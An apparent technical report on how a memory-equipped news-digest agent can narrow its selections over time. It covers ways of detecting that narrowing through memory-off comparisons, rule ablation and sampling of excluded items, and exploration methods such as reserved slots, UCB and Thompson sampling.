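*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) measured how often agents act on the preferences they remember. For each of 1,000 preferences, it tested whether an agent could recall the preference when asked directly and, separately, whether the agent applied it in a task where it should matter. For example, an agent might recall a user's pollen allergy when asked but still plan a spring picnic without considering it. The best of the 16 systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered.

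They also varied how strongly the user expressed each preference. The table shows how often two of the systems could recall it.

| How the user expressed the preference | Mem0 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| As the main point of a message | 97.7% | 99.3% |
| Through related behaviour and questions | 52.3% | 80.4% |
| In passing, during another task | 30.9% | 49.0% |

A cut is most like a remark in passing, because the analyst is trying to get the digest out, not to describe their tastes. It is probably weaker evidence of what they want, since it contains no words. The agent could easily miss the analyst's new job if they mention it only while asking for shorter paragraphs.

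Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference but not acted on it. When the user had mentioned the preference in passing, the model usually failed to pick it out even when the researchers gave it the right conversation. In 19% of these cases, it failed even when they gave it the preference in plain words. An agent can therefore correctly answer "Do I want news about accessibility?" and then leave accessibility out, so the analyst should check the next draft as well as the answer. The study didn't include preferences that changed, so it doesn't show how often an agent follows an old preference instead of a new one.

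### Do the drafts change the analyst?

Several recent experiments suggest that AI-written text can influence the people who work with it, but none involved someone who only cuts.

The most direct evidence concerns autocomplete. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on subjects such as standardized testing. Some saw suggestions that favoured one side. In the first experiment, their opinions ended up closer to that side than those of people who wrote alone, by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. In the second experiment, warning people about the bias did not help.

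Suggestions also affect which subjects people write about. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré et al., 2026) analysed 1,291 essays about social media. If a writer had seen a suggestion on a topic, the odds of that topic appearing in the essay were about four times as high, and the odds of it appearing in the writer's own words were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association may exist because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already written. But the researchers randomly assigned writers to a positive or a critical assistant, and the two groups wrote about noticeably different topics. In interviews, some writers described arguing against suggestions they had rejected, so a rejected suggestion can still direct someone's attention.

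In other studies, people edited whole drafts, as the analyst does. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people to write a paragraph on a political question and then to edit an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed only 23% of the AI versions, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Yet readers thought the AI-assisted paragraphs expressed more extreme opinions. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, had 81 people edit drafts of personal texts such as wedding vows. The edited drafts remained closer in style to the model's writing than to the participants' own, but participants found them just as authentic. Both studies show that people accept text they would not have written, which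 is one more reason not to count an unedited draft as approval. Neither shows that anyone's views or tastes changed.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that neutral essays on whether money leads to happiness were nearly 70% more common among people who relied heavily on a language model. But participants with access to the model chose how much to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have used it more.

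The analyst only cuts text and doesn't compose arguments, so they may be influenced less than these writers. In the first autocomplete experiment, reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect than writing with the suggestions. But people can be influenced without writing. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and working with it made their later judgements more biased.

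The digest could also, more subtly, change what the analyst expects it to contain. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, observes that omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reader has to recognize what is absent. After a year without rail freight, the analyst might stop thinking a transport digest should cover it. This is a guess, and one reason for caution is that the experiment on a YouTube-like site found no detectable effect on political opinions. An operator could check for this change by asking the analyst to choose from the week's 30 headlines before seeing the draft.

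### How long a rule should last

A developer can limit how long a rule stays in force in four ways, and each suits a different kind of change.

A fixed expiry date is best when the agent knows how long a situation will last. If the analyst mentions the budget, the agent can store "Leave out cycle lanes until 31 March." Without a known date, the developer has to guess one.

With decay, a rule gradually loses weight unless new evidence supports it. For example, the weight could be

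w = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the number of weeks since the last supporting evidence and h is the half-life. Suppose h is 8 weeks and the agent deletes a rule when its weight falls to 0.25, which takes 16 weeks. The last cut of a cycle-lane story was on 16 February, so the agent deletes that rule on 8 June. If the budget was the reason for the cuts, cycle lanes return ten weeks late, but they do return without anyone having to remember them.

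Suppose that on 5 January the analyst also wrote, "Always include official reports on fatal accidents." No such report appears for months, so nothing renews the rule, and the agent deletes it on 27 April. By the time a report comes out on 9 November, 44 weeks after the analyst wrote the rule, the rule's weight would have been 2^(−5.5), or about 0.02. The agent may leave the report out, and the analyst may never find out. The rule was still valid but hadn't been needed. Keeping it until November would require a half-life of more than 22 weeks, which would also keep cycle lanes out of the digest until shortly before Christmas.

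The agent can avoid this dilemma by counting occasions instead of weeks, where an occasion is a Monday when the candidate pool contains something the rule applies to. If the half-life is three occasions, the cycle-lane rule's weight falls to 0.25 after six occasions, or about 18 weeks, while the accident rule keeps its full weight until a report appears. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) describes a memory that handled one user's preferences in a similar way. It crossed out outdated tastes for spicy food and pork, but kept the user's limits on restaurant ratings and delivery times even when the current request didn't involve them.

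Under renewal by evidence, the agent keeps a rule for as long as new edits support it. This works for rules about what to include, because the analyst can react to the included items. But a rule that excludes a subject prevents the cuts that would renew it, so it eventually expires even if it is right. Counting unedited drafts as support, as CIPHER does, would instead keep such a rule indefinitely, whether or not it was right. A sensible compromise is for the agent to include one item on the subject when the rule's weight gets low, and restore the rule if the analyst cuts the item. With one trial every 18 weeks, three unwanted subjects would take up about nine of the digest's 520 places a year.

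The agent can also ask whether a rule still holds. PAHF would not ask about a rule that seems to settle the matter, so the developer has to make the agent ask based on the rule's age or how much it has excluded. An analyst who has adapted to the drafts may say yes out of habit to a bare "Do you still want me to leave out cycle lanes?" The question would be better with two or three headlines that the agent left out, ideally without the slant. The agent should save such questions for rules that exclude a lot or that the analyst once stated in words. The accident rule should end only if the analyst says so.

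## How to measure narrowing in a running agent

How much the analyst edits the digest is a poor guide to whether it is narrowing, but an operator who suspects narrowing will probably check this first because the figure is already in the log.

### Why fewer edits prove little

If the analyst made three cuts a week in spring and makes one a week in autumn, the drafts may have improved. They may also have narrowed to only safe items, or the analyst may have given up correcting them.

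The amount of editing depends on the editor as well as the draft. Misra and colleagues attribute edits to deficiencies in the draft, so on their account more editing means a worse draft. But in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, a 2025 study of authors revising abstracts, those with doctorates edited AI-generated abstracts substantially more than others did, while less experienced authors took fluency for quality. If the analyst hands the digest to a new colleague, the edit distance may fall even though the drafts are the same. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revising their own texts added about 15 words after feedback from an objective AI and 7 after feedback from a mildly flattering one, but the quality of the final texts did not differ significantly.

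The Bayesian example shows roughly how much cuts should fall. With an even rotation, the analyst cuts 3.6 items a week. An agent that dropped exactly the three unwanted subjects would reduce this only to 3.0, because the analyst also cuts 30% of wanted items. If cuts fall to one a week, either the agent has learned the reasons for the other cuts, such as a page limit, or something has gone wrong.

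The operator can find out by occasionally sending the analyst a draft that the agent wrote with its memory off. Some items will be about subjects the analyst has said they don't want, and others about subjects the agent excluded only because the analyst had cut items about them.

| Explanation for fewer edits | Items on subjects rejected in words | Items on subjects excluded because of cuts |
|---|---|---|
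| The drafts got better | Analyst cuts most | Analyst cuts most |
| The drafts got narrower | Analyst cuts most | Analyst keeps most |
| The analyst gave up | Analyst keeps most | Analyst keeps most |

An attentive analyst leaves in about one unwanted item in ten, so if rejected items remain in the drafts on three different Mondays, the analyst has probably stopped editing. The analyst should know that some drafts will contain rejected items, but not which ones, because they may edit those drafts more carefully than usual.

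### Log the pool and fix the categories

For every run, the operator should save the whole candidate pool, the draft, the edited version, the stored preferences in the prompt and the model version. The agent has to collect the pool without reading its stored preferences. If it reads "Leave out parking" before it searches, it may not look for parking news. A run with memory off on that pool would then leave out parking too, so comparing the two runs would not reveal the omission.

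The operator also needs to use the same categories in every run. The digest's 30 subjects could fall into five categories: public transport, walking and cycling, driving and parking, technology, and policy. A separate model without access to the memory should label every item in the pool before the agent selects any. If a model instead invented categories for each finished draft, it might put seven bus stories in seven different categories, making a narrow digest look varied.

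### Track coverage and entropy

Class entropy can measure how evenly a draft is spread over the five categories. Ten items spread evenly give log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. If seven items fall into one category, two into another and one into a third, the entropy is

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.16 bits.

This is about as varied as an even spread over 2.2 categories, since 2^1.16 ≈ 2.2.

Entropy is less useful for the 30 subjects. A digest with ten items on ten subjects always has an entropy of 3.32 bits, even if the subjects are the same every week. The operator should instead count how many different subjects the agent covers over at least nine weeks, because an agent that picked ten at random each week would cover about 21 of the 30 in three weeks and 29 in nine.

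Small drafts also tend to look less varied than the process that produces them. If the agent drew ten items at random from five equally common categories, the average entropy would be 1.98 bits, and only about 1% of drafts would reach the maximum of 2.32. A fall from 2.32 to 2 bits is therefore weak evidence of narrowing.

Neither measure detects popularity bias, because both can stay the same when the agent replaces one subject with a more popular one. To detect it, the operator could record how many news outlets carried each story and compare the draft's average with the average for a draft written with memory turned off.

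### Compare with a memory-off run

Suppose the digest was evenly spread in March, with an entropy of 2.32 bits, and has a 7-2-1 split in September. The operator runs the agent on the September pool with memory off and asks the analyst about any items that appear only in that draft.

| September pool | Memory-off draft | Usual draft | Analyst's view of the missing items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
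| Mostly one category | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits | Not needed | The news changed |
| Still varied | 2.32 bits | 1.16 bits | Doesn't want them | The user changed, and the memory followed |
| Still varied | 2.32 bits | 1.16 bits | Wants them | The memory is wrong |
| Still varied | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits | Not needed | The model or its instructions changed |

The memory-off run shows whether the stored preferences caused the difference, but only the analyst can say whether they want it. If the analyst's preferences changed and the memory was not updated, both drafts may still be varied, and the change will appear as more cuts in one category.

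The operator should run each version several times, because a model can select different items from the same pool. If two memory-off drafts typically differ in two items, a two-item difference between the usual draft and a memory-off draft is no evidence that memory had an effect. The operator should also keep the instructions identical across runs. Tan and colleagues point out that answers to reworded questions are not directly comparable with repeated answers to one question.

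An operator should also check that the memory really is off. Feng and colleagues asked models about users' preferences without giving them any of the conversations, and every model answered fewer than 3% of the questions correctly. An operator could ask the memory-off agent which subjects the analyst dislikes. If it answers correctly, the preferences are reaching it another way, perhaps through old drafts in a shared folder. The agent should also not save anything to memory during the memory-off run.

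### Remove one stored rule at a time

If the memory is wrong, the operator can remove one rule, repeat the run on the same pool, and see which items return. Searching the memory for rules that mention the missing subject is quicker but less reliable, because a rule can affect items it doesn't mention. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for excessive personalization, found that models consistently gave more attention to retrieved memories than to the user's request, after adjusting for length.

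*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) uses this kind of comparison to decide whether an agent should save a memory. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the agent wrongly notes that the user is vegetarian. The method generates three test requests for each memory: one where it should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where something has changed so that the memory may no longer apply. A model answers each request with and without the memory. One judge picks the better answer without being told which one used the memory. Another checks whether the memory caused the difference, since two answers can differ by chance.

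For the rule "Leave out parking", the three tests could use a pool with routine parking news, a pool with no parking news, and a pool with the court ruling on disabled parking bays. The method gives +1 if the memory helps in the first test and −1.5 if it causes harm in the third. If the rule correctly removed the routine news, had no effect on the second pool and wrongly removed the ruling, it would score 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is a reason not to keep it.

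The method matched real users' decisions roughly 75% of the time, but keeping every memory would have matched them 72% of the time. When accuracy is calculated separately for the memories users wanted to keep and those they didn't, then averaged, the method scores 64% and keeping everything scores 50%. The method is therefore more useful for finding suspicious rules than for deleting them automatically.

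Removing one rule at a time also fails when two rules do the same thing. Both "No policy news" and "Prefers practical news about services and technology" can keep policy out of the digest. If the operator removes either rule, the other still excludes policy, so both look harmless. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem by planting false memories among the five an agent retrieved to answer a question. Removing one memory at a time identified 68.3% of the false memories when a single planted memory contradicted the truth, but only 12.3% when two made the same false claim.

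Their own method adds the memories in random order and averages the effect of each one. Suppose a draft has two policy items when neither rule is in memory, and none when one or both are. Whichever rule is added first removes two items and the other removes none, so each gets an average effect of −1. This method identified 83.2% of the duplicated false memories. But with 12 rules and the researchers' 16 random orders, the operator would have to test up to 170 combinations of rules, compared with 13 when removing one rule at a time.

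It takes less work to remove rules one at a time and add up the items that return. If six items are missing compared with the memory-off draft but only four return this way, more than one rule may be suppressing the same item. The operator can then remove all the rules related to policy at once. These removals should apply only to the test. Yang and colleagues also leave the stored memory unchanged, because a memory that harms one task may help with another.

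### Ask the user about what the agent excluded

People are good at correcting mistakes they can see. According to *For the record*, human review lowered the rate of clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. To correct omissions, the analyst needs to see a list of them.

A language model can't reliably do this review for the analyst. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people judged answers to their own questions and did not consistently prefer those that drew on their own memories. Automatic evaluators favoured such answers more often than the people did. A model might therefore approve an exclusion that the analyst would reject.

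The analyst should review only the items that a rule excluded. With 30 candidates and ten places, the digest leaves out 20 items every week, and many would be welcome if there were room. The operator could draw 30 headlines at random from the past few months of rule-based exclusions and ask the analyst about each one, "Would you have wanted this in the digest?"

If the analyst wants none of the 30 items, the probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰, where p is the share of wanted items among all the exclusions. This probability falls to 5% when p is 9.5%, so the operator can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 10%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 3/n as a shortcut for this upper limit in samples of more than 30. It also warns that finding no cases doesn't prove that there are none. If rules exclude six items a week, a share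 of 9.5% would still mean losing about 30 wanted stories a year. If the analyst wanted just one of the 30 items, the upper limit would rise to 15%.

The result is even less informative about any single rule. With six equally active rules, the sample contains about five items per rule. Even if the analyst wants none of the five parking items, up to 45% of all excluded parking items could be wanted, again with 95% confidence. The operator should therefore review more items for rules that exclude many items.

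Lawyers have a similar problem when software helps them choose which documents to read for a court case. They sample the unread documents to estimate elusion, the share that is relevant. A sample of 2,399 is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on this number. At 30 headlines a month, the analyst would need almost seven years to review that many. A small sample that the analyst finishes is more useful, especially if the operator chooses it to test a particular rule.

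### Weight the log by the chance of being seen

Recommender researchers often try to correct the log instead of asking users for more feedback. With inverse propensity weighting, they divide each reaction by the item's propensity, the probability that the system surfaced it. If the digest agent surfaces a parking item with probability 0.1 and the analyst keeps it, the item counts as ten kept items, because on average it stands for itself and nine similar items that the agent left out.

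Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, apply this to a wide range of measures. To estimate the share of all candidates that the analyst would keep, the formula is

R = (1/N) Σ δᵢ/pᵢ.

N is the number of candidates and pᵢ is the propensity of item i. The sum covers only surfaced items, and δᵢ is 1 if the analyst kept the item and 0 if they cut it. The estimate is right on average because an item the analyst would keep contributes 1/pᵢ with probability pᵢ, which averages out to 1.

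Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on film ratings. They revealed only 5% of the ratings, and some were more likely to be revealed than others. One set of predictions had a true average error of 0.102 and another had 0.026. A plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 for the first set and 0.173 for the second, so the worse predictions looked better. The weighted averages matched the true values.

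A digest has far less data. Suppose the pool contains one parking item on each of ten Mondays, the agent surfaces each with probability 0.1, and the analyst would keep 70% of them. The weighted number of kept items averages seven, which is correct, but in any one ten-week period it can only be a multiple of ten. The probability is 48% that it is zero, 36% that it is ten, and 15% that it is 20 or more. Reducing the typical error in the share to ten percentage points would take about 650 Mondays, or 12.5 years.

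Schnabel and colleagues also describe a version that divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. It often varies less but is slightly biased. When every parking item has the same propensity, it equals the share of surfaced parking items that the analyst kept. It can't be calculated if the agent surfaced no parking items, which happens in 35% of ten-week periods.

The method also depends on correct propensities, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls obtaining them an open question. A language model doesn't output the probability that it will select an item. The operator could repeat the selection 20 times and count, but even an item that never appeared could have a probability of up to 14%. Having a separate program add a few items at random and record the probability it used is more reliable. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) uses propensities to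 correct for several kinds of bias at once, but this probably doesn't make the method easier to use with one person's data.

If the agent never surfaces parking, parking's propensity is zero and its weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) confirms that the method then becomes biased, and one of the remedies it considers is to leave those options out of the analysis. For the digest, that would leave out the subjects the operator is worried about. Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support*, instead use the log for options the system has tried and test the others live. An operator who publishes a weighted estimate should therefore list the subjects it doesn't cover.

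### Compare the mix with past interests

Another test from recommender research is calibration, which checks whether the mix of recommendations matches the user's past interests. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of someone who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films, for whom a calibrated list would contain about 30% action. With no other information, always predicting romance gets the next film's genre right 70% of the time, while predicting genres in proportion to past viewing gets it right only 58% of the time. A system optimized only for accuracy can therefore drop action films completely.

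Steck measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

C = Σ p(g) log₂ (p(g)/q(g))

Here p(g) is the share of category g in the user's history, and q(g) is its share in the recommendations. The result is in bits if the logarithms are base 2, and it is zero when p and q match exactly. Steck mixes 1% of p into q to avoid dividing by zero.

If the operator compares the 7-2-1 digest with the even mix from March, C is about 2.5 bits, mostly because two categories are missing from the digest. But by September, the items the analyst has recently kept may also split 7-2-1, because the agent offered little else. If the operator used those items as the baseline, C would be zero, because the agent has narrowed the baseline along with the digest.

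Steck acknowledges that calibration alone doesn't help users escape a filter bubble and suggests adding a small share of every category to the target. If the 7-2-1 history is weighted at 80% and an even mix of all five categories at 20%, the new target is 60%, 20%, 12%, 4% and 4%. The two missing categories would then each get about one item every two or three weeks.

The result depends heavily on which history the operator uses. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) point out that old preferences may no longer apply, so some of the methods they describe give recent behaviour more weight. This helps when tastes change, but in the digest it would also make the target follow the agent's narrowing sooner. A better target is the mix the analyst chooses from a full list of headlines, renewed once or twice a year. The operator should also combine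 at least ten drafts for the comparison, because one item makes up 10% of a single digest.

### When to investigate

No study has established warning thresholds for such an agent, so those below are judgments. For the entropy false alarms, we assume that the agent selects at random from five equally common categories. For the review false alarms, we assume that the analyst says yes to 10% of unwanted items and 70% of wanted ones, as in the Bayesian example.

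| Warning sign | False alarms to expect |
|---|---|
| Entropy below 1.5 bits in one run | About two a year |
| Entropy below 1.5 bits in two runs in a row | About one in 14 years |
| Entropy at least 0.5 bits below the memory-off draft in one run | About three a year |
| The same gap on average over four runs | Very few |
| Analyst wants at least one of five items that a rule excluded | 41% of correct rules |
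| Analyst wants at least two of five | 8% of correct rules |

The four-run gap is the best routine warning because most changes in the news don't affect it. A strike or an election could easily keep the entropy below 1.5 bits for several weeks, but it would affect the memory-off draft too. When the gap appears, the operator should start removing rules and show the analyst five items for each suspicious one. If the analyst wants two of the five, that is a good reason to suspend the rule, since this test would catch 97% of rules that exclude a wanted subject. With 12 correct rules, the test would also produce about one false alarm per review, so the operator should ask the analyst before deleting any rule.

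For coverage, a reasonable warning sign is when the usual drafts cover at least five fewer subjects than the memory-off drafts over 12 weeks. A gap of three would be normal in the Bayesian example, because the analyst doesn't want three of the subjects. Until the log covers 12 weeks, the operator will learn more by asking the analyst about excluded headlines than from these statistics.

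## Which exploration methods carry over

Deleting a faulty rule brings one subject back, but the agent can soon drop it again or drop others. In exploration, the agent regularly shows items that its stored preferences would exclude or rank low, to learn about them. Recommender developers have several methods for this, but most were designed for systems that get far more feedback than one analyst provides.

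To compare the methods, suppose the agent now excludes 20 of the 30 subjects. In the Bayesian example, the analyst wants all but three subjects, so the analyst wants at least 17 of the 20 excluded ones.

### One reserved place a week

The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random option with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the option with the best record so far. Reserving one of the digest's ten places for an excluded subject is much like setting ε to 0.1. Reserving a place requires no past feedback, so it doesn't matter that the analyst makes few cuts.

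Using one place a week for trials gives 52 trials a year, or 2.6 for each of the 20 excluded subjects. If the analyst wants a subject, they keep a trial item on it with probability 0.7, so the chance that they keep at least one of two items is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The agent should take the subjects in turn, because if it drew one at random each week, any given subject would have a 7% chance (0.95⁵²) of getting no trial all year.

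The analyst would keep about 61% of trial items, compared with 70% of ordinary items, so giving a place to trial items would lose only about five kept items a year. Even if all 20 subjects were unwanted, the loss would be about 31 of 364 kept items.

But rotation is slow. A subject the user wants gets its first trial after about ten weeks, and in 30% of cases the next trial is another 20 weeks away, so the average wait is about 19 weeks. If the agent still drops subjects at the first cut, a restored subject typically disappears again within about a month.

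A restored subject therefore needs a protected period. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for collecting and sharing images, does this for new content. An item stays in a special pool until it has gathered enough positive reactions or become very unlikely to do well. The digest agent could show five items on a restored subject and keep the subject if the analyst keeps at least three of them. A wanted subject would pass with probability 0.84 and an unwanted one with probability 0.01.

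### A list to tick

The agent could instead send the analyst a list of the excluded subjects every quarter and ask them to tick the ones they want back. The analyst would make 80 quick decisions a year, and the list would not take up any places in the digest.

Nobody has measured how accurately an analyst would tick such a list. If the analyst recognized each wanted subject with probability 0.7, no better than with a single trial item, the first list would bring back about 12 of the 17 wanted subjects. In the same quarter, the reserved place would test 13 subjects and bring back about eight.

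People seem able to judge short descriptions of their interests. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of thousands of users of a large video platform about interest labels written by a language model. More than 80% of respondents said the label was a very or extremely close description of a group of videos they had watched. But those users remembered the videos, whereas the analyst hasn't seen what the agent left out. An analyst who reads "Parking" may not think of court rulings on disabled bays, so the list should include one or two recent headlines for each subject.

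The list of subjects doesn't help an analyst who ignores it, and an analyst used to a narrow digest may leave wanted subjects unticked. The reserved place in the digest is a useful backup because it tests reactions to real stories. If the analyst has ticked most of the subjects they want, only a few subjects are left to rotate through that place.

### Upper confidence bounds

A reserved place treats a subject with one cut the same as a subject with ten. UCB takes the amount of evidence into account. Its classic version, UCB1, gives each option a score of

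kept/n + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of items the agent has surfaced on the subject and t is the number it has surfaced on all subjects. The first term is the share of items the analyst kept. The second is a bonus that is larger when the agent has less evidence.

Suppose the agent has surfaced 300 items in 30 weeks. UCB1 scores each subject by adding a bonus to its keep rate. If the analyst kept one of three parking items, parking scores 0.33 + 1.95 = 2.28. A subject with nine of ten items kept scores 0.90 + 1.07 = 1.97, so UCB1 would put parking first despite its lower keep rate. If the agent rotates evenly through the subjects, the bonus stays above 1, the largest possible difference between two keep rates, until the agent has surfaced 12 items on every subject. That takes 36 weeks, during which UCB1 would make little use of the analyst's edits.

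Reducing the bonus solves this problem, but with so little data, a small change in the size of the reduction can decide whether a subject ever returns. Suppose a subject needs a score of 0.8 to get into the digest. At 30% of the full bonus, parking scores 0.92 and returns at once. At 20%, it scores 0.72 and doesn't return until ln t has grown enough, which happens when the agent has surfaced about 3,500 items, almost seven years after it started.

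Pinterest uses a simpler bonus that Gudmundsson and colleagues give as

α / √(1 + β × impressions),

where impressions are the times the site has shown an item, and α and β set the size of the bonus and how quickly it shrinks. This bonus never grows while an item is off the screen. That suits Pinterest, where new images constantly arrive and old ones can be retired, but in the digest it could exclude parking forever. A digest agent that uses either bonus should therefore also have a maximum gap between trials, such as six months.

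### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling handles small counts better. For each subject, the agent keeps a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible keep rate is. It starts at Beta(1,1), where all rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible. Each kept item adds one to the first number, and each cut adds one to the second. After one kept item and two cuts, parking has Beta(2,3), with an average keep rate of 2/5.

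Before each run, the agent draws a rate at random from every subject's distribution and shows the user the subjects with the highest draws. A subject with nine kept items and one cut has a Beta(10,2) distribution, which averages 0.83. Parking's draw is higher than that subject's only 3.3% of the time.

Parking doesn't have to beat the best subject, though, because the digest has ten places. If each of the other 29 subjects has seven kept items and three cuts, parking gets a place on about 6% of Mondays, or three times a year. That is close to the 2.6 trials from the reserved place, but the frequency now depends on the evidence:

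| Parking's record | Distribution | How often parking appears |
|---|---|---|
| One kept, two cut | Beta(2,3) | About three times a year |
| None kept, two cut | Beta(1,3) | About once a year |
| None kept, three cut | Beta(1,4) | Once every three or four years |

The last row is a problem because a single month with a page limit could cause three cuts. The agent should count those cuts as one occasion, and it needs a maximum gap here too.

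The starting distribution matters even more. Starting from Beta(1,1) leads to Beta(2,3), which implies a 0.4 probability that the analyst would keep the next parking item. The Bayesian example starts by assuming that most subjects are wanted and gives 0.63 for the same record. Beta(1,1) is too pessimistic because it ignores what the agent already knows about a typical subject.

Pinterest had a similar difficulty with new images. Gudmundsson and colleagues first based the starting point on how well the provider's other content had done, and later on a model's prediction. They combine the prediction α with the evidence as

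(αN + e) / (N + n),

where e is the number of positive reactions, n is the number of impressions, and N determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh the prediction. In the Bayesian example, the analyst keeps 64% of items on average. With α = 0.64 and N = 10, one kept item and two cuts give (6.4 + 1)/13 = 0.57, a much more reasonable estimate than 0.4.

### Retrying less often as evidence grows

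Apple tasting, the problem of learning only about the apples one tastes, has its own schedule for retrying rejected cases. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, use a version by Helmbold and colleagues that tastes an apple it expects to be bad with probability

√((m + 1)/t),

where t is the number of apples tasted so far and m is the number of mistakes found. After four tastings without a mistake, the probability is 1/2. After 100, it is 1/10. If three of the 100 tastings revealed mistakes, it rises to 1/5, so the learner checks more often when its rejections have proved unreliable.

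Brantley and colleagues tested the schedule on a program that learned to label words, for example as names of people. The program could use a readily available but unreliable source or ask an expert. If it wrongly predicted that the two would agree, it didn't ask the expert, and the mistake went uncorrected. Without the random checks, the program learned faster but ended up substantially worse on two of three tasks, while on the third the checks made no difference.

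The schedule is too demanding to copy directly. With 20 excluded subjects each Monday and a shared count, trials would take up about 130 places in the first year, a quarter of the total, even if none revealed a mistake, and more if some did. The schedule also assumes reliable feedback, which Brantley and colleagues had from a simulated expert.

The digest agent can keep the principle and make the gaps between trials of a subject grow with the square root of the number of trials. If the first gap is 20 weeks, the next three are about 28, 35 and 40 weeks. With 20 subjects, the trials fit into one reserved place a week. The analyst then sees an unwanted subject less and less often, but the agent never stops trying it.

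### Diversity re-ranking

Re-ranking doesn't retry anything. It changes the order of the available items so that the list is less repetitive. The standard method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), builds the list one item at a time, each time adding the item i with the highest value of

λ × rel(i) − (1 − λ) × max sim(i, j).

Here rel(i) is the item's relevance to the user, and max sim(i, j) is its similarity to the most similar item j already on the list. The developer chooses λ between 0 and 1, and a lower value gives more weight to variety.

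Suppose the digest already has one story on electric cars. A second electric-car story has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to the first, while a story on rail freight has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2. With λ = 0.6, the second electric-car story scores 0.54 − 0.32 = 0.22 and the rail freight story scores 0.36 − 0.08 = 0.28, so the rail freight story is added. Scoring stories this way could reduce popularity bias without any feedback from the analyst.

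MMR can't undo a misread preference. If the rule "Leave out parking" removes parking items before the re-ranking, MMR can't select them. If the rule only lowers their relevance to 0.1, even a parking story unlike anything else on the list scores at most 0.06 and still ranks below the rail freight item.

The evidence that re-ranking widens a list is also mixed. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) compared MMR with other methods on film ratings. MMR produced more repetitive lists than ordinary collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users liked. The average similarity between films was 0.44 for MMR and 0.37 for collaborative filtering. Bianchi's own method, which fills up to two-thirds of the list from groups of films the user has rarely watched, lowered the similarity to 0.26. But only 2% of its lists contained a film that the user had gone on to rate highly, compared with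 80% for collaborative filtering.

Bianchi also had a language model simulate 300 users and choose between lists of ten films with and without exploration. When the simulated users had a history of 50 films, 61% preferred exploration, compared with 38% when the history was ten films. This suggests waiting to explore until the agent knows the analyst fairly well, though a model's choices between film lists are weak evidence of what a person reading a digest would prefer.

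### Adding new subjects

The agent benefits from a growing candidate pool only if it adds subjects to the original 30, because a rule against a subject also applies to every new story about it.

The edit log is a poor guide for choosing those subjects. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that even recommenders designed to explore remain subject to the feedback loop if they learn from a platform's own records. It instead uses a language model to propose new interests, which made recommendations more novel and improved their quality.

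A digest agent could copy how the system by Wang and colleagues divides the work between a language model and a simple program. The model summarizes a user's interests and suggests three new, related ones for each. For every request, the program picks one existing and one new interest at random, so the model doesn't decide which suggestion gets tried. In a live test of more than 30 days, users engaged with 0.04% more topics, a tiny effect, though the comparison group already had a highly optimized recommender.

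Videos found through the new interests appeared 41% less often than those found through existing ones, because a later ranking step let fewer of them through. When users did see them, they were 13.6% more likely to watch. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranking step undervalues new topics. But that step let through only the most promising of these videos, so the advantage might shrink if it let through more.

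A digest agent could propose two new subjects a quarter and try each in the reserved place. This would help an analyst whose interests have grown, but it would not help with parking.

### Does exploration pay off over time?

The best evidence that exploration helps users comes from large platforms. *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) linked pleasant surprises to a better long-term experience for users. The benefit is hard to measure directly. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023) point out that ordinary experiments on exploration often show no effect or even a loss, because when one group of users explores, the other group also benefits from the videos it discovers.

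Bi and colleagues designed experiments that measure how exploration changes the pool of content and then link growth in that pool to users' long-term experience. Gudmundsson and colleagues consider it well established that users engage more when a platform has explored more of its content.

The immediate loss in engagement from exploration can be very small. *Online Matching* (2023) divided roughly ten million new videos into ten parts and used one recommendation slot to let a group of users explore a single part, which kept that group's discoveries separate from everyone else's. Overall engagement fell by 0.05%.

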